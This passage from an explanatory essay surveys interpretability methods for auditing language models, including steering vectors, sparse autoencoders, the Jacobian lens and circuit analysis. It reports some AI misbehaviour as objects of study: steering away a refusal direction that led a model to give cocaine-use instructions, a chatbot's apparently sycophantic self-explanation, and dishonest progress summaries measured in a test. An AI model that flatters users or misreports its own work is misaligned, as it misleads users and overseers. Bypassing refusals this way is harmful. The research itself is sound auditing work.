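The largest claim for this approach comes from a February 2026 paper in *Science* by Daniel Beaglehole, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, Enric Boix-Adserà and Mikhail Belkin. According to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*, the team looked for 512 concepts in five classes: fears (of marriage, insects or buttons), fields of expertise, moods, fondness for a place such as Boston, and personas such as Ada Lovelace.

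The method needs fewer than 500 training samples and less than a minute on one graphics processor for each concept, according to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026). A follow-up paper, *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026), reuses the training data and explains how to make it. The researchers take 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make of it", and ask the model for its thoughts on each. Half of the prompts also begin with an instruction to play a role, such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage."

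At each layer, an algorithm called a recursive feature machine then looks for the direction that best separates the two halves. It alternates between two steps:

1. Fit a function f that predicts from an activation whether the prompt contained the instruction. The prediction depends on how close the activation is to each training example. The distance between activations x and z is √[(x − z)ᵀM(x − z)], where M is a table that sets how much each direction counts. At first, all directions count equally.
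2. Compute the gradient of f at each training activation, which shows which changes to the activation would alter the prediction most. Multiply each gradient by itself to form a table (∇f ∇fᵀ), and use the average of these tables as the new M.

Suppose f depends only on the first entry of a two-number activation. Every gradient then has the form (g, 0), so the new M has a positive number in its top-left corner and zeros elsewhere. The next round therefore uses only the first entry. After the last round, the concept's direction is the one along which M is largest (its top eigenvector), here (1, 0). To steer the model, the researchers add that direction to the activations at nearly every layer.

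To score the result, the researchers put five questions to the steered model, such as "What is the scariest thing in the world?" when the concept is a fear. They use GPT-4o to judge whether each answer expresses the concept. They try several steering strengths, keep the best result for each question, and average over the five.

Keeping the best result makes the test easier to pass. If each irrelevant answer had an independent 5% chance of passing, a concept tried at ten strengths would pass about 40% of the questions by luck. The test also doesn't penalize clumsy answers. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) uses a stricter score, the harmonic mean of 0-to-4 ratings for the concept, the fit to the user's instruction and the fluency. An answer rated 4, 4 and 1 scores 2 instead of the ordinary average of 3, and a zero on any rating makes the score zero.

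The team looked for 512 concepts, and the follow-up shows that finding them depends on which token the method learns from and how the training examples are labeled. Every prompt to the small Llama model ends with the same four formatting tokens, which mark the start of the assistant's turn. The original method learned its directions from the third of these. Davarmanesh and colleagues instead chose a token at each layer by its attention to the role-play instruction, which is how much information the token takes from those words. They then also replaced the yes-or-no training labels with the amount of attention. The table gives the average share of questions that Llama 3.1 8B passed.

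| Class | Original token | Token chosen by attention | With graded labels as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 10.3% | 72.7% | 91.5% |
| Places | 20.0% | 77.9% | 95.6% |
| Personas | 62.5% | 62.7% | 93.6% |
| Expertise | 54.7% | 78.6% | 96.5% |
| Moods | 99.0% | 99.0% | 96.9% |
| Average | 49.3% | 78.2% | 94.8% |

The last column used ten strengths and the others six, but giving the second method the longer range changed its class scores by at most five percentage points, so luck from trying more strengths doesn't explain the improvement. The elaborate algorithm explains only part of it. With the token chosen by attention and ordinary labels, subtracting one average from the other scored 74.4%, against 78.2% for the recursive feature machine. Linear regression, another simple method, scored only 50.8% with ordinary labels but 83.5% with graded ones.

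An auditor using the original method to search this model for fears would have missed most of them, even though the model could express nearly all of them. Failing to find a concept is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks it. The UC San Diego team also reports that newer and larger models were more steerable. They could not test closed models such as Claude, because steering requires access to the activations.

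### A hidden personality or a part to play

Radhakrishnan told MIT News that models "have these concepts in them, but they're not all actively exposed". Steering a model into talking like a conspiracy theorist does not show that conspiracy theories were part of its worldview before the steering.

The training data are evidence against this. Half of the prompts instruct the model to play the part, so the direction comes from the difference between the model's activations when it is acting and when it is not. Adding the direction later makes the model play the part without being told to. This shows that the model can imitate how such a person talks, as we would expect from a program trained to continue anyone's prose.

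Steering's high success rate is another reason to doubt that it reveals hidden personalities. If it did, Llama 3.1 8B would contain devotees of both Copenhagen and Cairo, Aristotle and Max Planck, and people terrified of mushrooms, blood and bathing. *Persona vectors*, which describes a similar automated method, states that the method can in principle extract a direction for any trait from a definition alone. Because such a procedure can find almost any trait in a model, finding a trait this way doesn't show that it is characteristic of the model.

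Some of the steered answers also look like acting. When Llama was steered towards Einstein and asked to describe its work to a child, it addressed its listener as "mein young friend". *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) warns that a language model used as a judge may rate such caricatures above subtler, more realistic portrayals, because the trait is easier to detect in a caricature.

Weakening a concept can reveal more than strengthening it. Chatbots normally refuse some requests, but when the *Science* team weakened the refusal concept in one model, it gave instructions for using cocaine. This showed that the model normally relies on that concept. A similar test for a hidden conspiracy theorist persona would first check whether the model's activations point further in the persona's direction than a comparison model's do during ordinary questions about vaccines or space travel. It would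 then remove that direction and check whether the answers became less suspicious. If they stayed the same, the model would be able to perform the persona but wouldn't normally rely on it.

The capacity still matters, even if it isn't a personality. In UC San Diego's examples of boosting a conspiracy mindset and political bias, one model claimed that NASA faked a picture of the Earth to hide that it is flat, and one claimed that the COVID vaccine was poisonous. If a single direction can shift answers on several such subjects, the model's associations behind those answers form something like an outlook. That outlook belongs to a role, much like the preferences Llama 3.3 70B expressed as Bernie Sanders or Donald Trump. A user's prompt, fine-tuning or steering can activate the role.

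### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and steering start from a concept that somebody has named. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a whole dictionary of features from unlabelled activations. For each activation a, it chooses an amount f₁, f₂ and so on for every entry in the dictionary, with none below zero, and tries to rebuild the activation from them:

â = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a direction of length 1, and b is a fixed offset. Training adjusts the dictionary and the rule for choosing the amounts so as to minimise

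|a − â|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which discourages using many entries at once, and λ sets the penalty's strength.

The two-neuron example shows why the penalty is necessary. The text about a nurse in France had the activation (0.5, 0.87). Amounts of 1 for "nurse", 1 for "France" and 0 for "carburettor" reproduce it exactly, but so do 1.5, 1.5 and 0.5, because equal amounts of all three features cancel out. The penalty is lower for the first answer, whose amounts add up to 2 instead of 3.5. That answer is also the correct one, so the autoencoder has removed the interference that halved both readings. It can't recover the features of a text that has all three in equal amounts, because the activation is the same as for a text with none of them.

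The penalty also causes errors. If "nurse" is the only feature present, with strength 1, and λ is 0.2, the amount that minimizes the total of error and penalty is 0.9 rather than 1, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the small error. The penalty may reduce a weak feature's amount to zero.

In practice the errors are large. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton and colleagues, 2024) reported that Anthropic's autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations of one middle layer. An association carried in the remaining variance, up to 35%, would not appear in any list of the features. Later designs change the penalty and how the network chooses amounts, but they still leave a remainder. When Guo and colleagues change a feature, they keep this remainder in the activation so that its loss doesn't distort the result.

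The features in the dictionary come without names, so a researcher or another language model reads the passages in which each one is most active and proposes a label. A good check is to use the label to predict where the feature will be active in new text. If the strongest examples are all about hospital nurses, "nurse" is a reasonable label, but if the feature also responds more weakly to nannies, maids and secretaries, "women in service jobs" would be closer. An auditor who read only the label "nurse" would miss the association they wanted to find. Barez and colleagues also note that some features never activate, some are duplicates, and some concepts are split between several features. A second training run can produce a different dictionary.

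Anthropic's best-known demonstration strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until Claude kept bringing its answers back to the bridge. But when Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods in *AxBench*, they found that the autoencoders were not competitive on two small Gemma models. Plain prompting was best at producing a concept in the output, and subtracting average activations was among the best at detecting one.

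Part of the problem may be how researchers choose features. They usually pick those whose activity correlates with the behaviour they want to change, but Guo and colleagues found that this is a poor guide. They gave a Gemma model the words "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and it assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Switching off the feature that ranked first for the task barely changed that probability, while switching off the 23rd raised it to 0.403.

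The researchers picked this example after seeing the results, but the pattern was similar in four combinations of model and autoencoder. When switching off a feature had an effect, a simple probe correctly predicted whether the output's probability would rise or fall in only 17–35% of cases. That is worse than a coin toss, perhaps partly because the probe uses only the last position in the text and so predicts no change for features that are active only earlier. Predictions from the model's gradients, which take one extra backward pass per prompt, were right in 91–97% of cases. Using gradients to choose features could make autoencoders more useful for steering, though these results don't show that they would then beat prompting.

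### Finding what nobody suspected

A probe for social class detects only social class. The *Science* method is also limited to concepts chosen in advance, which Radhakrishnan presents as an advantage. He compares unsupervised methods such as sparse autoencoders to fishing with a big net, which brings up many fish to sort through, and his own method to using "bait for the right species". His method is the better choice for an auditor who already suspects that a model is biased against poor users, but it won't find a prejudice that nobody has thought of.

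Of the methods here, only the sparse autoencoder can find concepts that nobody thought to look for, because its training doesn't depend on a list of concepts. (Methods that translate activations into words, such as the Jacobian lens, are also open-ended.) But it finds individual features, and an association is a link between two features. A dictionary with a million features has about 500 billion pairs, far more than anyone could examine.

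An auditor can reduce the work by choosing one side of the link in advance. For example, they could run many pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they mention a nurse or a surgeon, and rank all the features by how much their activity changes. If a feature for apologies or low pay ranked near the top, the auditor would have found a link that no list headed by Julia and Ben could have revealed. They would then have to switch that feature off and see whether the model's treatment of nurses changed. The search still begins with nurses, so it would miss a prejudice against beekeepers unless somebody thought to run it on them.

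## What a model can and cannot put into words

The simplest way to look for a prejudice that nobody has thought of is to ask the model which prejudices it has. This requires no word lists or access to the weights. Chatbots will usually answer, but it is much harder to tell how reliable their answers are.

### A chatbot explains its own slant

Jonathan Cook, who writes a newsletter on Substack, describes an exchange between Claude and John Menadue, a former Australian diplomat who founded the policy journal *Pearls and Irritations*. Menadue had asked for a summary of a report by Francesca Albanese, a United Nations special rapporteur, on media coverage of Gaza. According to Cook, Claude criticised Albanese herself instead of summarising her report. When Menadue questioned this response, Claude attributed it to its training on "vast quantities of Western media and US government framing". It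 called the bias structural and advised him to be cautious about its first answers on US foreign policy, Israel, China and Russia.

This is one user's unverified account, passed on by a writer who shares the complaint. We can ask what Claude's explanation is evidence of without deciding whether the first reply was unfair to Albanese.

The explanation may be true. Buyl and colleagues found that chatbots' descriptions of political figures vary with the developer's region, and Waight and colleagues traced some of what models write to state influence on their training text. But a model has no record of which texts shaped a particular answer, so Claude couldn't look this up.

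Claude may also have repeated an explanation from its training text. Many articles describe how chatbots pick up the slant of English-language sources, and a model trained on those articles can give the same explanation for any answer a user calls biased.

Claude may instead have fitted its explanation to the questioner. Chatbots tend towards sycophancy, telling users what they seem to want to hear, and Cook thinks this is what happened. Claude's reply complimented Menadue on his deep knowledge of Palestine, Australian politics and health policy. Yet Cook treats what Claude wrote about its training as an admission, and he relies on a similar explanation from Google's Gemini for why the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek resembles Western ones. If chatbots adapt such statements to their audience, both of these also need independent support.

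A model's confession that it is slanted can be true and still be poor evidence of a slant. Suppose 90% of slanted models would confess under this kind of questioning, but so would 80% of models with no slant. Someone who was 50% sure beforehand that a model was slanted should be only about 53% sure after it confesses, since 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8) is about 0.53. To find out whether the real figures are this close, a tester could have other users make the opposite complaint about the same summary. If Claude told them that its training had made it too sympathetic to Albanese, its confessions would depend on the questioner's complaint.

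Claude also told Menadue that he would get the original response again if he started a new conversation. This kind of self-report is more useful because anyone can check it.

When researchers have compared models' accounts of themselves with other evidence, the two have often disagreed. Gemini 2.0 Flash nearly always followed a stereotype about careers in Zhao and colleagues' pairing test, but rarely agreed with it when asked. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) mentions earlier work from Anthropic in which a model's explanation of how it had added some numbers had little to do with how it had reached the sum.

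### How the Jacobian lens finds a word

To check a model's report against the activations that produced it, researchers need to read those activations without relying on the model's own account. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a paper from Anthropic, introduced a method for this, the Jacobian lens. It looks for words that the model could readily produce, now or later, if the text called for them.

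The method builds on the way a model chooses its next token. The activation at the last layer passes through a fixed table W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary and turns the activation into a score for each. The lens works out how an activation at an earlier layer would affect those scores:

1. Run the model on a text and pick a layer and a token position.
2. Differentiate the last-layer activation, at that position and at every later one, with respect to the activation at the chosen layer and position. This gives a Jacobian, a table of derivatives in which each entry shows how much one number in the last-layer activation changes when one number in the earlier activation increases slightly.
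3. Average these tables over all starting positions, all later positions and 1,000 texts similar to those used in training. This leaves one table, J, for each layer.
4. Multiply W by J. Each row of the result still belongs to one token, but it is now a direction at the chosen layer.

The direction for "spider" is therefore the one that, averaged over many texts, most raises the score of "spider" at that point or later. To read an activation h, the researchers compute W · norm(Jh), where "norm" is the model's usual rescaling, and list the highest-scoring tokens.

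An invented example makes the averaging in the third step easier to see. Its activations have only two numbers, and each pair shows how much a word's score rises with a small increase in the first number and with a small increase in the second.

| | Effect on "nurse" | Effect on "France" |
|---|---|---|
| First text | (0.4, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.1) |
| Second text | (−0.4, 0.8) | (0.6, −0.1) |
| Average | (0, 0.8) | (0.6, 0) |

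The first number makes "nurse" more likely in one text and less likely in the other, so its effect averages out. The second number makes "nurse" more likely in both. For the activation (0.2, 1), "nurse" then scores 0.8 and "France" 0.12 (leaving out the rescaling), so "nurse" ranks first.

The lens counts later tokens because a model often prepares material before using it. Neel Nanda, who leads a team studying the inner workings of models at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses invited by Anthropic. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball", even though that is unlikely to be the next word. An older method, the logit lens, applies W directly to the activations of earlier layers, as if every layer used the same coordinates.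 Nanda notes that a Jacobian lens restricted to the current token did only slightly better than the logit lens in the paper's comparisons, so most of the measured improvement comes from counting later tokens.

Unlike a sparse autoencoder's directions, the lens's directions come labeled with words, but only words in the model's vocabulary. A concept that takes several tokens to write has no direction of its own, so "prompt injection" (instructions hidden in a text to hijack a chatbot) shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to combine them.

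Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the activations that a few of these directions can combine to produce. They usually allow up to 25 directions, each multiplied by a number that is zero or greater. Without a limit on their number, the directions could combine to produce almost any activation, because the vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers.

### Swapping the words

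The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was high on the lens's list just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced the "Soccer" direction with an equal amount of the "Rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby".

This is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had chosen the directions for their effect on what the model says. So they also measured each concept without the lens. They took the activation after "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for other concepts. They then split the result into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, scaled both to the same size, and repeated the swap with each.

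They did something similar with questions that require an unstated step, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model must infer that the animal is a spider, though the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The table shows how often a swap worked. In the naming task, a swap counted as working if it brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers. For the two-step questions, it had to make the new answer the most likely one.

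| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| The lens's own directions | 88% | 60% |
| The J-space part of the separate measurement | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the relevant J-space content held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part made up only 6–7% of the variance of the concepts in the naming task and roughly 10–15% in the two-step questions, yet it accounted for most of the effect in both. The two-step result is the stronger evidence because the way the lens is built doesn't guarantee that the model reasons with the words it is poised to output. Swapping the animals also took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers, whereas both swaps should take effect at the same depth if the "spider" direction merely contained a bit of "8".

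A swap doesn't always carry over to other questions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that replacing "France" with "China" changes the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. Across the paper's 16 kinds of question, about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked most reliably for countries and poorly for number words. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or represents them there in a way the lens doesn't capture.

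### What the model does without the words

The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations. That figure doesn't show how much the J-space matters, because variance measures only how much activations differ. To see what the rest could do alone, the team removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every token, except those for the words the model was about to write. Even the heaviest version of this intervention barely affected the model's ability to classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions or find facts in a passage, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero.

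A model can also use the same information through the J-space in one task and without it in another. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages and swapped the name of the language in the J-space. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish.

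Sometimes the information doesn't enter the J-space until the model is asked about it. A model that continues a text with lines of even width has to track the length of each line, but no numbers appeared in the lens while it did so. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and the model answered "46". Changing the forties to sixties in the J-space changed that answer to "65" but didn't affect where the model broke its lines.

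These results suggest one reason a model might sincerely deny a stereotype that it follows. Choosing "she" after "nurse" may be more like continuing a Spanish passage than naming its language. If so, the choice could depend on activations outside the J-space. The model would then answer a question about stereotypes with whatever it has learned to say about them, which may not be what produced the pronoun. This is a guess by analogy with languages and line lengths, and testing it would take a similar swap experiment on pronouns.

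Avoiding an answer seems to depend on the J-space more than giving it does. Dehaene and Naccache describe an experiment, inspired by one of their suggestions, in which a model read a passage about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then had to name either the country the passage implied or a different one. Removing the "France" direction from the earlier J-space layers hardly affected how well the model named France when asked to, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name another country. A chatbot that has learned to avoid stereotyped answers may similarly have to represent the stereotype to do so, so finding a stereotyped word in the lens wouldn't show that the model endorses the stereotype.

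An instruction can also make a word appear in the lens. When the researchers told models to ignore a concept while copying out an unrelated sentence, the concept appeared in the lens less often than when they told the models to think about it, but more often than when they didn't mention it. An auditor who tells a hiring model to disregard sex could therefore find "sex" in the lens because of the instruction.

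### Reports that miss or invent something

Researchers can test a model's self-reports against a known answer by adding a direction to its activations. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that they might have planted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. While the model read the question, they added the direction for a word such as "lightning". The model named the right word in most trials, and adding "lightning" didn't make it write the word anywhere else in its reply. Directions outside the J-space produced few correct reports, even when added at several times the strength.

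The model could also report a planted thought when none had been planted. When the researchers started its reply with a claim that it had detected one, the most likely next word was "elephant". The lens had already shown "elephant" while the model was reading the question, so the report reflected something in its activations but was wrong about where it came from. Claude's explanation to Menadue could be wrong in the same way. "Western media" might have been something it was ready to say after he complained, and not a cause of the reply he complained about.

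In another test, the team asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare and lower food costs. They then began its reply with the option it had rejected. The model argued for that option in 88% of cases and never defended its original choice. Yet the word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens right after the imposed choice. It appeared much more weakly when the team imposed the model's preferred option or a factual error.

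An auditor who read only those arguments would get the model's preferences backwards. Gurnee and colleagues call the hidden "BUT" an unstated objection. They may be right, but we can't tell from one conjunction what the objection is, or whether the word is only a sign that the text contradicts what the model would normally write.

The lens may help auditors tell when a chatbot is playing a role, as Llama 3.3 70B did when it expressed the preferences of Bernie Sanders or Donald Trump on request. When Sonnet 4.5 played a character, such as a cynic or a demon, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked highly at the start of its turn. They didn't when the prompt identified it as Claude, and they never ranked highly in the base model. This suggests that the fine-tuned model distinguishes its usual role from others, at least in some cases. An auditor could look for these words when a chatbot gives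 a startling opinion, although their absence wouldn't prove that the opinion was the chatbot's own.

The vividness of a model's account of its own experience isn't evidence that the account is accurate. When researchers removed the most active J-space directions from some of the middle layers of Claude models, the models described their own experiences in flatter, more mechanical terms. Their descriptions of an imagined person waiting for dreaded news became flatter in the same way, which suggests that the models draw on a general ability to write about experience in both cases.

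Training a model to describe its principles can change how it behaves, however. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 mid-task, asked it to reflect, and trained it to reply with reflections based on Anthropic's written principles. They then tested it without asking it to reflect. In one test, the model had to summarise its progress after the conversation had shown it inventing a software bug. The training lowered its average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing J-lens directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. The model's statements about itself became more accurate because its conduct changed to fit them, which doesn't mean that it could have described its conduct beforehand.

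### How far outside experts accept the result

The paper compares the J-space to the global workspace, a theory of the human brain that Dehaene and Naccache helped develop. In this theory, most mental processing is automatic, and a person can report only the small part that reaches a workspace where many other processes can use it. Dehaene and Naccache think the parallel is close. They were in touch with the Anthropic team during the work, and their suggestions led to some of the experiments.

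Dehaene and Naccache doubt that access to a workspace makes self-reports trustworthy, since people have such access and still make up explanations for their own choices. They suspect that the J-space has the same weakness, citing a model that misdescribed how it did addition, but they say that nobody has documented this well enough. They add that 25 active words may amount to only one or two ideas at a given layer, since many are facets of the same thing.

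The external commentary is by Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, most of them at Eleos AI Research, a non-profit that studies whether AI systems could be conscious. They accept that some of a model's representations are especially available for report and reasoning, but are less sure that these representations form a single system. The lens picks out directions that have a large effect on later text, so we should expect those directions to influence many parts of the network, even if each does so by its own route. In an audit, words that reach the output by separate routes needn't be evidence about each other.

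They also doubt that the lens's words match the model's concepts. "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" may each have a direction, while "sheepdog" may have none. The list also can't show whether a dog is doing something or having something done to it.

Nanda's response is the most useful on whether the result holds for other models. The paper's experiments used Anthropic's models, whose activations outsiders cannot read, but he reproduced its core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, which has public weights. He is convinced that models have some kind of working memory and that the lens gives an approximate view of it, but he does not accept every detail of the paper's account. He expects the lens to miss important things and produce many false alarms, and would use it mainly to suggest hypotheses for other methods to test.

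The lens's biggest limitation for inferring a worldview is that it produces a list of words, which, like a word pairing, isn't a claim that could be true or false. If it shows "nurse", "woman" and "caring" while a model reads a job application, the model might be assuming that nurses are caring women, noticing that the applicant assumes this, or preparing to avoid the cliché.

### Descriptions that another model can check

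A natural-language autoencoder is meant to overcome this limitation by describing an activation in sentences. One model writes the description, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both are trained to keep the difference between the original and the rebuilt activation small, as in a sparse autoencoder, but the information passes through ordinary text instead of a list of features. Gurnee and colleagues say that methods of this kind can express relations between concepts, which the Jacobian lens cannot, but that they require much more computation and add a risk of confabulation, meaning descriptions with no basis in the activation.

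The rebuilt activation provides a check on faithfulness. If a is the original, â the rebuilt version and ā the average activation, the share of the variance that the description recovers is

1 − |a − â|² / |a − ā|²

with both distances averaged over many activations. For a single activation of (3, 4), an average of (0, 0) and a rebuilt version of (3, 3), the result is 1 − 1/25, or 96%. A description that had nothing to do with the activation would normally score close to zero, so a high score is good evidence that the text carries information about it.

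Accurate reconstruction is weaker evidence that every statement in the description is true. Suppose the description is "a nurse apologising to a surgeon called Ben", and the activation contains nothing about the name. If the second model has learned to ignore names, it will rebuild the same activation with or without "Ben", and the score won't change. The first model has also learned from ordinary text which details usually appear with nurses and surgeons, so it may add a detail just because it is likely. This error would be especially likely to mislead an auditor looking for stereotypes, because the invented details would tend to be stereotypical.

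The two models could also come to use a word in a private sense. If the first wrote "harbour" whenever an activation had some unrelated property, and the second learned to restore that property from the word, they would score well but mislead human readers.

A description can also be accurate but leave out the part of a concept that controls the model's answer. In the naming experiment, that part made up only 6–7% of the variance, so a description could miss all of it and still score 93%.

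Testing a particular statement therefore requires an intervention. Suppose the text says that the model regards an applicant as submissive because she is a nurse. The auditor can have the second model rebuild the activation from the text with and without that clause, then put the difference between the two versions into the original model. If the original model's assessment of the applicant changes, the clause corresponds to something the model uses, though not necessarily to what the words mean to us. If the assessment doesn't change, the clause may be an invention, or it may describe something the model represents but doesn't use in assessing her.

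## Why one network supports several explanations

Even if a description of a model's activations passes an intervention test, a different description might pass it too. Suppose a hiring model rates applicants lower when they mention nursing. It might link nurses with women and rate women lower, or link nurses with low pay and rate low-paid workers lower. If both explanations predict every rating an auditor has observed and every effect the auditor has measured by changing the activations, the auditor can't say which is the "real" one.

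An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence and meets the chosen criteria. The idea comes from statistics. For example, if we know only that two numbers add up to 10, we can't work out either number, and measuring the sum more precisely won't help. We need a different kind of fact, such as the difference between the two numbers.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual criteria for explaining a network's inner workings single out one explanation. They call two explanations incompatible if they address the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Explanations at different levels of detail can both be true. For example, a model can favour women for nursing jobs and also have a neuron that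 makes "she" more likely.

### Exclusive-or in six hidden neurons

The researchers wanted a network small enough that they could check its possible explanations one by one. They trained a network to compute exclusive-or (XOR), which takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

Everyone knows what this network computes, but there are several ways to compute it. For inputs A and B, two of them are:

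- (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)
- (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

One strategy for finding out how the network does it starts with a circuit, a part of the network that can do the job alone. The researchers removed everything outside a candidate circuit, ran what was left, and computed

circuit error = 1 − (share of inputs for which the circuit and the full network give the same output)

A circuit that agrees with the network on three of the four possible inputs has an error of 0.25. Eighty-five different circuits had an error of zero.

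They then looked for a logic gate that each neuron in a circuit could stand for. This requires a cut-off between activations that count as 0 and those that count as 1, and there may be several places to put it. Here is a neuron with invented activations:

| A | B | Activation | Reading with a cut-off of 0.3 | Reading with a cut-off of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
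| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron computes OR with the lower cut-off and AND with the higher one. The choice also affects which gates can describe the neurons in the next layer, so the possibilities multiply. An interpretation is consistent if the value computed for each gate from the gates before it always matches the value read from the neuron. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, or 45,543 in total, not counting those that only swapped 0 and 1.

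The opposite strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that carry out its steps. Its criterion is causal alignment, which means that changing a step in the algorithm has the same effect on the output as changing the matching neurons. In the first formula above, "A OR B" and the output are both 0 when both inputs are 0. If we replace the value of "A OR B" with 1, its value for the inputs 0 and 1, the output becomes 1. So if some neurons represent "A OR B", copying their activations from a run with the inputs 0 and 1 into a run with two zeros should also change the network's output to 1. The score is the share of such swaps in which the algorithm and the network give the same output.

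Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on this network and found 159 ways of mapping their steps onto neurons with a perfect score, not counting any that was a narrower version of another. Both algorithms had perfect mappings, so causal alignment couldn't show which of the two the network uses, even though it is a much stricter criterion than matching outputs.

Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example in which two neurons each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. The input could be whether a text mentions a nurse, and the output whether the model writes "she". Either neuron alone reproduces the model's behaviour, so there are two smallest circuits, and each leaves out half of the mechanism.

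A further experiment does help in this case. If we set the first neuron to 0 while the text mentions a nurse, the full model still writes "she" because the other neuron is active. A circuit containing only the first neuron wrongly predicts that "she" will disappear. Only the circuit with both neurons predicts the results of all such interventions.

### From toy networks to language models

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. The circuit figures are underestimates because the researchers skipped the larger circuits to save time.

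Training a network on several tasks had the opposite effect. The researchers kept the hidden layers at three neurons and trained networks to compute up to six logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, then showed no clear change. The researchers had expected a fall because a network with more to do should have less spare capacity.

Language models are far larger than these networks but also learn far more tasks, so we can't tell from these trends how many explanations to expect. Méloux and colleagues also tested a bigger network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits. But they searched only its last few layers, which are about as small as the XOR network, so we can learn little about scale from the result. They accept that the problem may not affect language models, but think anyone who believes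 it doesn't should show why the problem would go away.

There is some evidence that one network doesn't support several explanations. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for continuing a repeated sequence (after "A B C D … A B C", the model should predict "D") from five Pythia models, a family of open language models. The circuits contained different connections depending on whether the tokens were common or rare, and even between repeated searches with equally common tokens. However, connections selected for only one frequency range also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

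Makou and colleagues conclude that the search finds interchangeable versions of one mechanism. If that is generally true, counting circuits overstates the number of distinct explanations. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which varied seven defensible choices in the analysis, found circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. Auditors would therefore have to test each time whether their circuits are equivalent.

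Groups of neurons raise the same difficulty. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked three small language models questions with an unstated step, such as identifying Simba as the hero of *The Lion King* in order to name the villain, Scar. Replacing the activations of 12 chosen neurons with those from a question about the hero made the models prefer "Simba" to "Scar", or the equivalent, in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each switch the answer.

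This was more common when the model had lower confidence in its original answer, although Yavuz chose the cutoff between high and low confidence after seeing some of the results. Finding a few neurons that can turn "she" into "he" after "nurse" therefore doesn't show that the association is located only in those neurons.

### Dictionaries that depend on the random start

Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a language model's activations using a learned dictionary of features, also begin training with random weights. These initial weights don't depend on the language model, so ideally they wouldn't affect which features the autoencoder finds.

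Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M with the same text in the same order, changing only the random initialization. Each feature an autoencoder learns has one direction for detecting it and another for rebuilding the activation. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible overall, and counted a feature as shared if both its directions had the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 45 degrees).

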